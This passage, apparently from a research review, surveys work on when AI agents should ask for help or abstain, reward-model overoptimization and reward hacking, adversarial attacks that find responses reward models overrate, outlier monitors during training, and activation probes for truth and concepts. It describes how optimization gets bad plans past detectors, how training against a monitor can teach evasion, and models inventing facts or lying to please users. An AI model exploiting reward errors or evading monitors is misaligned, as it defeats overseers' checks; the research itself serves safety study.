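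To see how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the new levels to decide when to ask. The one given the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, given only the agent's internal features, asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Both did far better than any of the practical triggers.

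Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin, because it could earn its training reward without them. This would explain why the agent became unsure only at the wall. The evidence is indirect, since the second policy may have ignored the coin because ledges were a good enough guide. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the internal features would be a more direct test. But if the explanation is right, no threshold could have made this agent ask at the coin.

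### How far practical triggers fall short

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. At each step, the agent could hand control to an expert or take it back. For each step of help, the agent lost a fraction α of the average reward per step, and a method's score combined its results for several values of α. At α = 1, an agent that left everything to the expert would earn a net reward of about zero.

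A developer normally has to set the threshold before seeing the new environment. Danesh and colleagues set it in the training environment, using a half-trained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again outperformed more sophisticated triggers in several. Triggers based on logits did better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. This is only weak evidence against novelty scores, because Deep SVDD ran with its default settings.

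They also built an oracle, a policy that learned when to ask by training in the test environment with the expert available. Practical triggers came close to it in three environments but fell well short in all five robot tasks. On the box-packing task, the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83 and the best practical trigger 0.73, a lead of 13.7%. On the other four, the oracle led by at least 20.9%, and by 40.3% on stacking a pyramid of blocks.

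Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test conditions closed little of this gap, except in two of the video games. Replacing the simple triggers with the oracle's more flexible policies made a large difference in 10 environments. The main weakness therefore seems to be relying on a single score and a threshold, rather than the choice of threshold. The oracle also did better in 15 environments when it could see the raw observations, which fits the finding about the missing coin.

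These results are more informative about skill than about goals. The test environments had larger mazes, harder levels or unfamiliar shapes and colours, so the agent mostly needed to recognize that it might fail at a familiar task. Even the CoinRun test levels differed in difficulty, whereas the earlier experiment had moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level.

### A threshold with a guarantee

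*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, a language model lists possible actions, always ending with "an option not listed here", and assigns a probability to each. KnowNo discards the options whose probability is below a threshold, which is set from cases where the right answer is known, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

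The threshold depends on the failure rate ε that the user will accept. The developers collect N calibration cases and record how much probability the model gave to the right answer in each. They rank these numbers from highest to lowest, and the threshold is the number in place

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the sorting machine has nine calibration cases and the owner accepts a failure rate of 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the machine gave the right answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.12, the threshold is the eighth, 0.30.

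| New object | Rube | Blegg | Not listed | Options left | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Rube | Acts |
| Red, furred cube (machine uses colour and texture) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Rube, blegg | Asks |
| Red, furred cube (machine uses colour only) | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Rube | Acts |

If a new case comes from the same source as the nine calibration cases, the probability the model gives to its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore ranks in the top eight, and reaches the threshold, at least 80% of the time. This holds however bad the model's probabilities are. A worse model produces a lower threshold, so more options reach it and the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo reached the target with both language models, but it asked for help in 67% of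 cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and they may not when a concept splinters. If the nine cases included no furred cubes, the 80% doesn't apply to furred cubes. The 80% is also an average over all cases. Even if one object in a hundred were a furred cube, both in calibration and in use, the machine could get every furred cube wrong and still meet its target. When the right answer is among the remaining options, the task still succeeds only if the person chooses it and the robot can carry it out.

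KnowNo used 400 calibration cases. It set a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, it ranked each calibration case by the lowest probability given to any of that case's right answers.

In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but its instructions revealed only some of these preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% for the same model without help. It asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which kept adding options until their combined probability reached a limit, had to ask on 72% of steps to plan equally well. KnowNo asked fewer questions, but a person would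 still have had to stay close to the robot.

### Whether language models hold back

A language model can also ask without a separate trigger, by replying with a question. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 models would avoid giving a definite answer to questions that shouldn't get one. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 such questions. For example, someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A model could pass by asking for the weight, saying that it didn't know, or adding a suitable caveat, so the benchmark measures more than asking.

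Recall is the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, 0.71. Across datasets, recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions nobody can answer, such as those about the future, to nearly zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed.

Model size made almost no difference to recall. Llama 3.1 scored 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. Training models to reason step by step lowered recall in two comparisons of a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from.

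| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B, trained from it to reason | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B, trained from it to reason | 0.81 | 0.46 |

Recall fell by 24 percentage points on average while accuracy rose. The models often invented the missing information, even when their reasoning included doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had some internal representation of whether a problem was solvable, but their answers didn't mention it. In terms of the loop, these models estimated uncertainty but didn't act on it.

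Instructions can change that to some extent. When Kirichenko and colleagues told models to ask for clarification instead of guessing what the user meant, recall improved with little increase in unnecessary caution. They doubt that this fixes the underlying problem, which they think is an inability to reason about uncertainty. The doubts models expressed in their reasoning suggest that part of the problem is simply that training rewarded definite answers. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 0.66, so reasoning training may not always reduce recall so much.

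### Clarifying questions in coding and agent tasks

Agents can also be trained directly to decide when a question is worthwhile. *CLEAT* (2026) did this and tested the agent on IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions. The agent asked about 85.6% of the vague ones. Its decisions were right 83.95% of the time overall, so it must also have asked about more than 16% of the clear ones. These figures are the best of the methods compared, so they don't show how often an ordinary model would ask.

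Other methods ask a question when candidate answers disagree. *CONTRA* (2026) describes ClarifyGPT, which has a model write several programs for the same request and runs them on the same inputs. If the request is to sort a list of customers, some programs might sort by name and others by date of joining. The outputs would then differ, so the system would ask which order the user wants. If every program sorts by name, the system doesn't ask, even if the user wanted dates. Researchers also check for needless questions. The benchmark that *CONTRA* uses mixes 419 incomplete programming tasks with 80 complete ones, and *ClarEval* (2026) penalizes coding agents for redundant questions.

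In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps a coding agent to have its questions answered. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask questions without limit of a simulated client that had all the requirements. It then had to write the software without further help. The researchers also tested two of the nine models with no questions allowed, and again with all the requirements supplied at the start. The table gives the share of tasks in which the software passed every test.

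| Model | No questions | After asking | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking therefore closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. Some of the remaining gap came from misunderstanding. When the researchers quizzed each model on the requirements after its conversation with the client, the models gave wrong answers about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements the client had fully explained. The models explained another 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements correctly but then wrote code that failed the tests for them.

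Newer and more capable models learned more from their questions. On the quiz, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 71.8%, the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol 78.1% and GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, 87.5%. This doesn't contradict *AbstentionBench*, because *SWE-Clar* explicitly tells agents to clarify important details and so doesn't test whether they would ask unprompted.

Asking also helps only if the user knows the answer. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the initial instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project. The researchers then built 64 tasks in which the user is unaware of some requirements. In one, payments keep timing out, and the user asks the agent to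 add a retry. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

The agent can ask the user questions in these tasks, but the user doesn't know about the double charges until they happen. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with a full specification. The gap remained even when the models had four attempts and received a report of what went wrong after each failure. In many failures, the agent never opened the record with the information it needed, or fixed the one reported problem without finding the rule behind it. An agent that checked the logs first could have told the user about the double charges instead of asking a question the user couldn't answer.

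### Missing facts and unsettled values

Most of these tests concern a missing fact or an unstated requirement, so the answer already exists. The dog has a weight, the client knows what the software should do, and the payment logs record which charges went through. Even in the food-sorting test, the simulated person had fixed preferences, and the robot only had to find out what they were.

*AbstentionBench* includes one dataset about values, called MoralChoice. Some of its moral dilemmas have no generally accepted answer, and a model should abstain on those. A model can pass by recognizing a familiar sort of controversy and describing both sides, without noticing that a concept that gave clear answers throughout training no longer does.

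The CoinRun experiment comes closer, because it separates two goals that training could not distinguish. But the expert knew that the coin was the right goal. In a comparable test for language models, researchers might teach a model a rule about consent from cases where people understood a request and agreed to it, then present a case where someone agreed without understanding. They would record whether the model asked before it acted. The test would also need some cases where the overseers had not yet decided what consent should require.

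## Why optimization finds the cases that detectors miss

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the difficult cases by moving the coin, translating the summaries or disturbing the spacecraft's sensor readings. A system that plans also influences which cases it meets. It compares many possible actions and carries out the one its learned reward scores highest, so it tends to pick actions that the reward overrates.

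### Meeting a bad plan and searching for one

Suppose a detector flags 99% of bad plans. If a system comes across one bad plan by chance, it has a 1% chance of getting past the detector. Now suppose the system searches and finds 1,000 bad plans that its reward function scores higher than any good plan. If the detector's misses are independent, about 10 of them pass, and the chance that none does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The system carries out the highest-scoring plan that passes, so it is almost certain to carry out a bad one, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

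Real plans are seldom independent, because many are small variations on one idea. A detector that misses one variation will probably miss the others. The table is based on the assumption that a detector always classifies near-copies the same way.

| The 1,000 bad plans | Average number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 10 | 99.996% |
| 50 ideas with 20 near-copies each | 10 | 39.5% |
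| One idea with 1,000 near-copies | 10 | 1% |

A search that repeats itself is therefore much less dangerous than one that tries many different ideas. The average number of misses is still 10 because, if the detector misses the single idea in the last row, it misses all 1,000 copies.

The problem is worse if the detector is more likely to miss plans that score higher. Suppose that of 1,000 bad plans, 900 are crude and the detector catches all of them, while 100 are subtle and it catches 90. It still catches 99% overall. But if the subtle plans score highest, a search will concentrate on them, and the detector catches only 90% of those. At that rate, it has about a 0.003% chance of stopping all 100 of 100 independent plans, compared with 37% at a rate of 99%. A detection rate measured on one collection of bad plans may therefore be much higher than the rate for the plans that a search selects.

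### Reward overoptimization

Reward models are convenient for measuring this effect, because optimizing a language model against a reward model is a search for outputs that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

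The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called reward overoptimization.

To measure the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling follows

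R(d) = d(a − b d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 responses per question. With about 570,000 responses, d is 3.5 and the gold score falls to 1.05. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for n up to 1,000, then found that it also fit results for n up to 60,000.

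Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, although only two sizes were compared and a more capable system might also search harder.

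The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### Why the true score falls

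Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score would not explain the fall. If the gold score were also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise, choosing a response whose proxy score is 2 points higher would raise the expected gold score by 1 point, so more optimization would always help. Gao and colleagues observed a decline, so they conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that something else is also going wrong.

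One likely cause is that optimization moves responses away from the data that trained the proxy. Dai, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) by training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the proxy's training data. They called a response supported if every token in it was possible at that point according to the predictor. They then paired responses generated during reinforcement learning with responses from the original model and checked whether the proxy ranked each pair in the same order as a gold model.

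The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The proxy scored some unsupported responses too highly, so the language model produced more of them as training went on.

### How much search the data can support

If too much search is harmful, developers need to know when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the right amount to the number of comparisons that trained the reward model. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given question. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the expected improvement over the original model is at most

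σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The logarithm comes from counting the relevant responses that the data can cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the question. The data contains no information about the others, so choosing one of those gives average quality. No method can do better than picking the best response that the data covers, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log N).

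More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. If every response is relevant (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises it by about 38%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM), because a smaller limit wastes some data and a larger one risks overoptimization. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted growth fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

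The theory leaves out the main purpose of a value concept. People train a reward model so that its judgements will carry over to new cases, but the theory treats the qualities of responses as independent, so knowing that one response is good gives no information about a similar one. The result helps in deciding how hard to search, but it can't identify the responses to which the concept no longer applies.

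### Ensembles and the errors they share

A natural defence is to train several reward models and distrust a response when they disagree. Thomas Coste and colleagues proposed three ways to combine the scores in 2023: take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, report that Coste's more cautious rules reduced reward hacking, which is the exploitation of a reward model's errors to get high scores. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

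Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished responses. They found that optimizing for one reward model did not necessarily improve the score from another trained on the same data. Several hypotheses can fit the same examples, and here an optimizer exploits the differences between them.

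Ensembles did better than single reward models. They worked best when their members had been pre-trained on general text with different random seeds, rather than sharing the same pre-training and differing only in the seed of their later training on preferences. But even the better ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors on some kinds of bad response.

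Shared errors limit how much adding models to an ensemble helps. If ten reward models each independently overrate 10% of bad responses, all ten will overrate the same response only once in ten billion bad responses. But if a common weakness makes all ten overrate the same 1% of bad responses, the ensemble will miss at least that 1%, however many models that share it the developers add. The ensemble is no better than the 99% detector, and a search that finds 1,000 different bad responses will probably get some past it.

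Tests under optimization support this concern. Dai and colleagues trained a language model against ensembles of four reward models, using either the lowest score or a penalty for variance among the scores. Most of the methods they compared with their own still led to overoptimization, and they argue that ensembles fail when all members overestimate the same unfamiliar responses. Training the members to differ, as DivDis and D-BAT do, might help, but only if developers have unlabelled examples that reveal the relevant difference.

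### A formula for caution

Hahami and colleagues show that Coste's three rules are all versions of one formula. If r is the uncertain reward for a response, the cautious reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible values of r, such as the scores from an ensemble, and a smaller β means more caution.

The formula comes from an imaginary game in which an adversary changes the probabilities of the possible rewards. The adversary minimizes the average reward plus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones. Its best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The cautious reward is the resulting average plus the penalty.

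Suppose eight members of an ensemble give a response a score of 2 and two give it −1. The ordinary average is 1.4. With β = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 83%, and the cautious reward is

−log(0.8 e⁻² + 0.2 e¹) ≈ 0.43.

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the probabilities is so large that the result is the ordinary average. When β is close to zero, the result is the lowest score. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly μ − σ²/2β, which is Coste's variance penalty. For other distributions, this is an approximation. The table uses the usual sample variance, which is 1.6 for these ten scores.

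| β | Cautious reward | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.2, the approximation is lower than any member's score, so the members' scores can't justify it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a few members give poor estimates of anything more detailed than the variance. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% with five members.

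Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to lower the reward, so developers have to choose to be cautious. The same paper derives a second formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument with no adversary. It gives 1.79 in the example, which makes the disputed response more attractive than the average does.

If all ten members make the same mistake and score the response 2, the variance is zero and the cautious reward is 2 for every β. The imaginary adversary can only reweight the members' existing scores, but an optimizer can search for a new response that all the members overrate. Hahami and colleagues derive the formula without training a model against it, so how well it works under that kind of search remains to be tested.

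### What makes an uncertainty estimate good

The formula needs an estimate of uncertainty, and *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of producing one. The first uses an ensemble of small networks attached to one language model, and the second uses an ensemble of adapters that adjust all the model's layers. The third switches off random parts of a model and measures how much its scores vary. The fourth calculates the uncertainty in the final layer.

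The researchers trained these reward models on three sets of preferences, with about 62,000 to 273,000 examples, and tested them on the benchmark RewardBench. Each model produced a range of plausible scores for every response, and counted as confident about a comparison if the ranges for the two responses didn't overlap. The main measure added points for confident correct answers and subtracted points for confident wrong ones.

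No uncertainty method was consistently best, and the choice of method mattered less than the size of the underlying language model and what it had previously been trained to do. Methods that left the language model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained to judge responses, whereas most earlier studies had started from a general model. Increasing the model's size brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models. If that explanation is right, developers can't count on larger models to make the warnings reliable.

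A constant offset in a reward model's scores distorts the energy score and can also make an ensemble's disagreement meaningless. If one member scores every response 3 points higher than another does, the two agree about every comparison, but the spread of their scores is large for every response. *RewardUQ* prevents this by training its ensembles to keep their scores centred on zero, a step it says developers often overlook.

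The paper leaves out reinforcement learning to study the estimates on their own. That makes the comparison cleaner, but RewardBench is a fixed collection of responses, and the experiment did not search for responses on which a model would be confidently wrong. The best method on this benchmark might not be the best one under optimization.

### Finding the failures first

Developers can run such a search themselves before they use a reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. The researchers add these responses to the training data as examples of bad answers, retrain the reward model, and repeat the process.

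The first test used a gold model in place of human judges. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target reward model scored a response above the average for ordinary responses while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Ordinary overoptimization, run for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance, met the criterion only 1.34% of the time. Many of its responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A moderate search may therefore do far less damage than one aimed at the reward model's weaknesses.

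The attack also worked on three leading reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed success in 100% of the examples for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the question. Llama-Nemotron could reward gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and Nemotron 340B could reward text without punctuation. A person would immediately notice any of these flaws, so a reward model can fail badly even where human values are clear.

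In the same experiments, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality for ordinary responses, where its correlation with the gold score was −0.05. For responses from the attack, the correlation was −0.70. Part of this difference probably arises because the attack favoured responses that the second reward model scored very low. Still, the result suggests using disagreement as an alarm only when it is unusually high, since a penalty on every small disagreement would mostly add noise.

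Bukharin and colleagues then tested the retrained reward models under reinforcement learning. They added about 1,000 examples, and after two rounds the attack stopped working. Language models could train against the improved reward models for two to three times as many steps before performance declined. Their best performance improved only slightly, and the whole process took three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

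This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the reward model was tested under the pressure it was meant to withstand. But the attack depends on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any bad response that both overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The attack failed after two rounds, which may mean that few errors remain or that the two models share the remaining errors.

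### Outliers during training

The methods above compare the scores of several reward models. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead use a single reward model to detect unusual responses. They train it to compress each response into a short list of numbers that keeps what helps predict people's preferences and discards as much of the rest as possible. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance between a new response's numbers and those of responses the language model produced before reinforcement learning.

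If the original numbers follow a normal distribution, the method can convert the distance into a probability. It flags a response if fewer than 1% of ordinary responses would be that far away. The share of flagged responses is called the Mahalanobis outlier probability. It should be about 1% before training, so a sharp rise is a warning that reward hacking may have begun.

In tests with four language models, this share stayed low early in reinforcement learning and then rose sharply as hacked responses appeared. GPT-4 labeled the hacked responses by checking for known patterns such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. The results were consistent across 15 datasets. The compression seems essential, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to hacking. This fits the earlier finding that a novelty score depends on the features it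 uses.

Here the language model was optimizing the reward, so the detector did face responses produced by a search, but in the monitoring tests nothing rewarded the model for avoiding the flag. Miao and colleagues also tried a harder use of the detector, lowering the reward during training in proportion to the distance. The share of outliers stayed low, but this is weak evidence of success because training directly penalized outliers. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to avoid the warning without giving up the behaviour the warning was meant to catch.

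GPT-4's comparisons of the finished responses are a more independent check. On prompts about harmlessness, a Llama 2 model trained with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against one trained with the same reward model but no penalty, and lost 16.3%, so the penalty seems to have improved the responses. GPT-4 could still have missed a new kind of reward hacking, particularly one that makes answers more convincing.

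Dai and colleagues also built their detector into training. Their method gives the lowest possible value to any token that the predictor classifies as impossible and leaves other values unchanged. With proxies of three sizes, the gold score kept rising with the proxy score, and the number of unsupported tokens stayed low. The method also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where the usual penalty for moving away from the original model had failed. This tests the detector directly under optimization, although a gold model again took the place of people.

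A response can consist entirely of supported tokens and still exploit a faulty value concept. The misleading explanation from the opening section would probably escape the penalty this way. Even for supported responses, the proxy in Dai's experiment disagreed with the gold model about 24% of the time, so a search can find plenty of errors among them.

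## Signals inside a language model that it is stretching a concept

A language model judging a misleading explanation might process it differently from a faithful one, even if the explanation passes every check on its text. A detector that reads the model's activations could then raise a warning even when the model's answer looks normal.

A model stretches a concept when it applies the concept to a case very different from the ones it learned the concept from. If it learned "death" from texts about people whose hearts had stopped for good, it stretches the concept when it applies it to a transplant patient. Stretching isn't always a mistake, since people extended "mail" to electronic messages without much trouble, so a signal of stretching is a reason to check a judgement rather than reject it.

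### How to read a concept from activations

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that uses this list to detect a concept. If x is the list, the probe computes w·x + b and converts the result into a probability. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, leaving the model unchanged. The weights also define the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for negative examples from the average for positive ones.

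*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) applies probes to six basic moral concerns from psychology, including care, fairness and loyalty. One probe for each concern at each of 16 layers gives 96 directions per model. The negative examples are neutral counterparts of the moral sentences, so a probe learns to distinguish moral text from neutral text. A probe trained this way isn't necessarily good at detecting whether "harm" fits an unusual case.

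A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It approximates the activations as

x ≈ ∑ a_j d_j + b,

where each d_j is a direction and most of the amounts a_j are zero for any one token. Researchers call each pair of a direction and its amount a feature, and they interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that broad moral concerns break up into finer features of this kind. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one cluster of the features for care tracked physical suffering. This is promising, because a detector could check whether such components still occur together.

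### Four candidate signals

Suppose a model represents each text about harm with three numbers. The first measures injury, and the second measures whether the victim objects. The third measures whether the victim is a digital copy of a person, and is zero throughout training. In the training texts, people are either injured and objecting or unhurt and content, so a probe that reads only the first number and a probe that reads only the second both fit the labels.

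| Case | Activations | Probe for injury | Probe for objection | Distance from nearest typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | 2, 2, 0 | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| Light bump, mild annoyance | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.8 |
| Large tattoo, willing client | 3, −2, 0 | 95% | 12% | 4.1 |
| Injury to an objecting digital copy | 2, 2, 6 | 88% | 88% | 6 |

The light bump can be detected because both probes have low confidence, and the tattoo because the probes disagree. Neither signal appears for the digital copy, which can be detected only by its distance from typical cases. But that distance would also be large for an ordinary assault described in an unusual dialect, if one of the model's internal numbers represented dialect. The fourth candidate signal is a feature that activates whenever the input is unfamiliar, which would not require collecting typical cases first.

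### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Features of this fourth kind exist for names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each type of name, they calculated how much more often each sparse-autoencoder feature was active on one group than on the other. They then ranked the features by their smallest difference across the four types and chose the highest, which ruled out features that worked only for basketball players.

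The resulting features worked across all four types. One became active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on "20 Angry Men", and another on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". The best features were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether these features affected the model's behaviour. When they added the direction for unknown names to the activations of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed the direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test, a feature that normally activates on text about undisclosed information predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful but far from reliable.

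In the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks something, and features for known names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it didn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model named a sport more or less at random.

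The mechanism can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the features for known names were active, probably because Karpathy's name was familiar, even though the model didn't have the answer. Suppressing those features eventually made the model decline to answer.

That failure is worrying for value concepts because "consent" and "harm" are among the most familiar words in a model's training data, even when someone applies them to a new situation. A feature that responds to the familiarity of the word could suppress doubt when the concept is being stretched. Neither study tested this. The interventions on Claude also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the features probably explain only part of the behaviour.

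### Typical and untypical members of a category

People see some members of a category as more typical than others. A robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin, and a dress a more typical item of clothing than a sticking plaster. If models represented typicality in the same way, low typicality could be a warning sign that a model is stretching a concept.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared more than 40 language models with human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from classic psychology experiments. The researchers first grouped the items by the models' internal representations. These groups matched the human categories well above chance, with an average score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

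They then measured how close each item's representation (such as "robin") was to that of its category name ("bird"), and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models. BERT, a small model from 2018 that reads text rather than generating it, reached 0.38, while most models that generate text were below 0.15. The layers that best separated the categories were worse at reproducing the typicality ratings.

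This is evidence against using closeness to a word as a measure of how well the word fits. It is weaker evidence that models don't represent typicality, because they could represent it along a direction that this measure ignores. The items were also things like fruit and furniture, which can be classified without moral judgment.

### Probes on new kinds of text

A probe is a concept learned from limited examples, so it can also stop applying in new situations. Researchers have studied this most closely with probes for truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that early truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". The probes may have learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

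Whether a probe still works on a new kind of statement can depend on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were nearly perfect on simple statements from layer 4 onward. When the same statements were negated, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on the negated statements. A developer who had tested only the simple statements would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

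In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), truth probes for medical questions mostly kept working when the style of language changed but failed when the questions came from a different exam. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

In the broadest of these tests, described in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a story, or in the sense of describing ethical behaviour (such as "I told the jury the correct information"). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but failed when the model lied to please a user by switching to the user's preferred answer (AUROC about 0.55).

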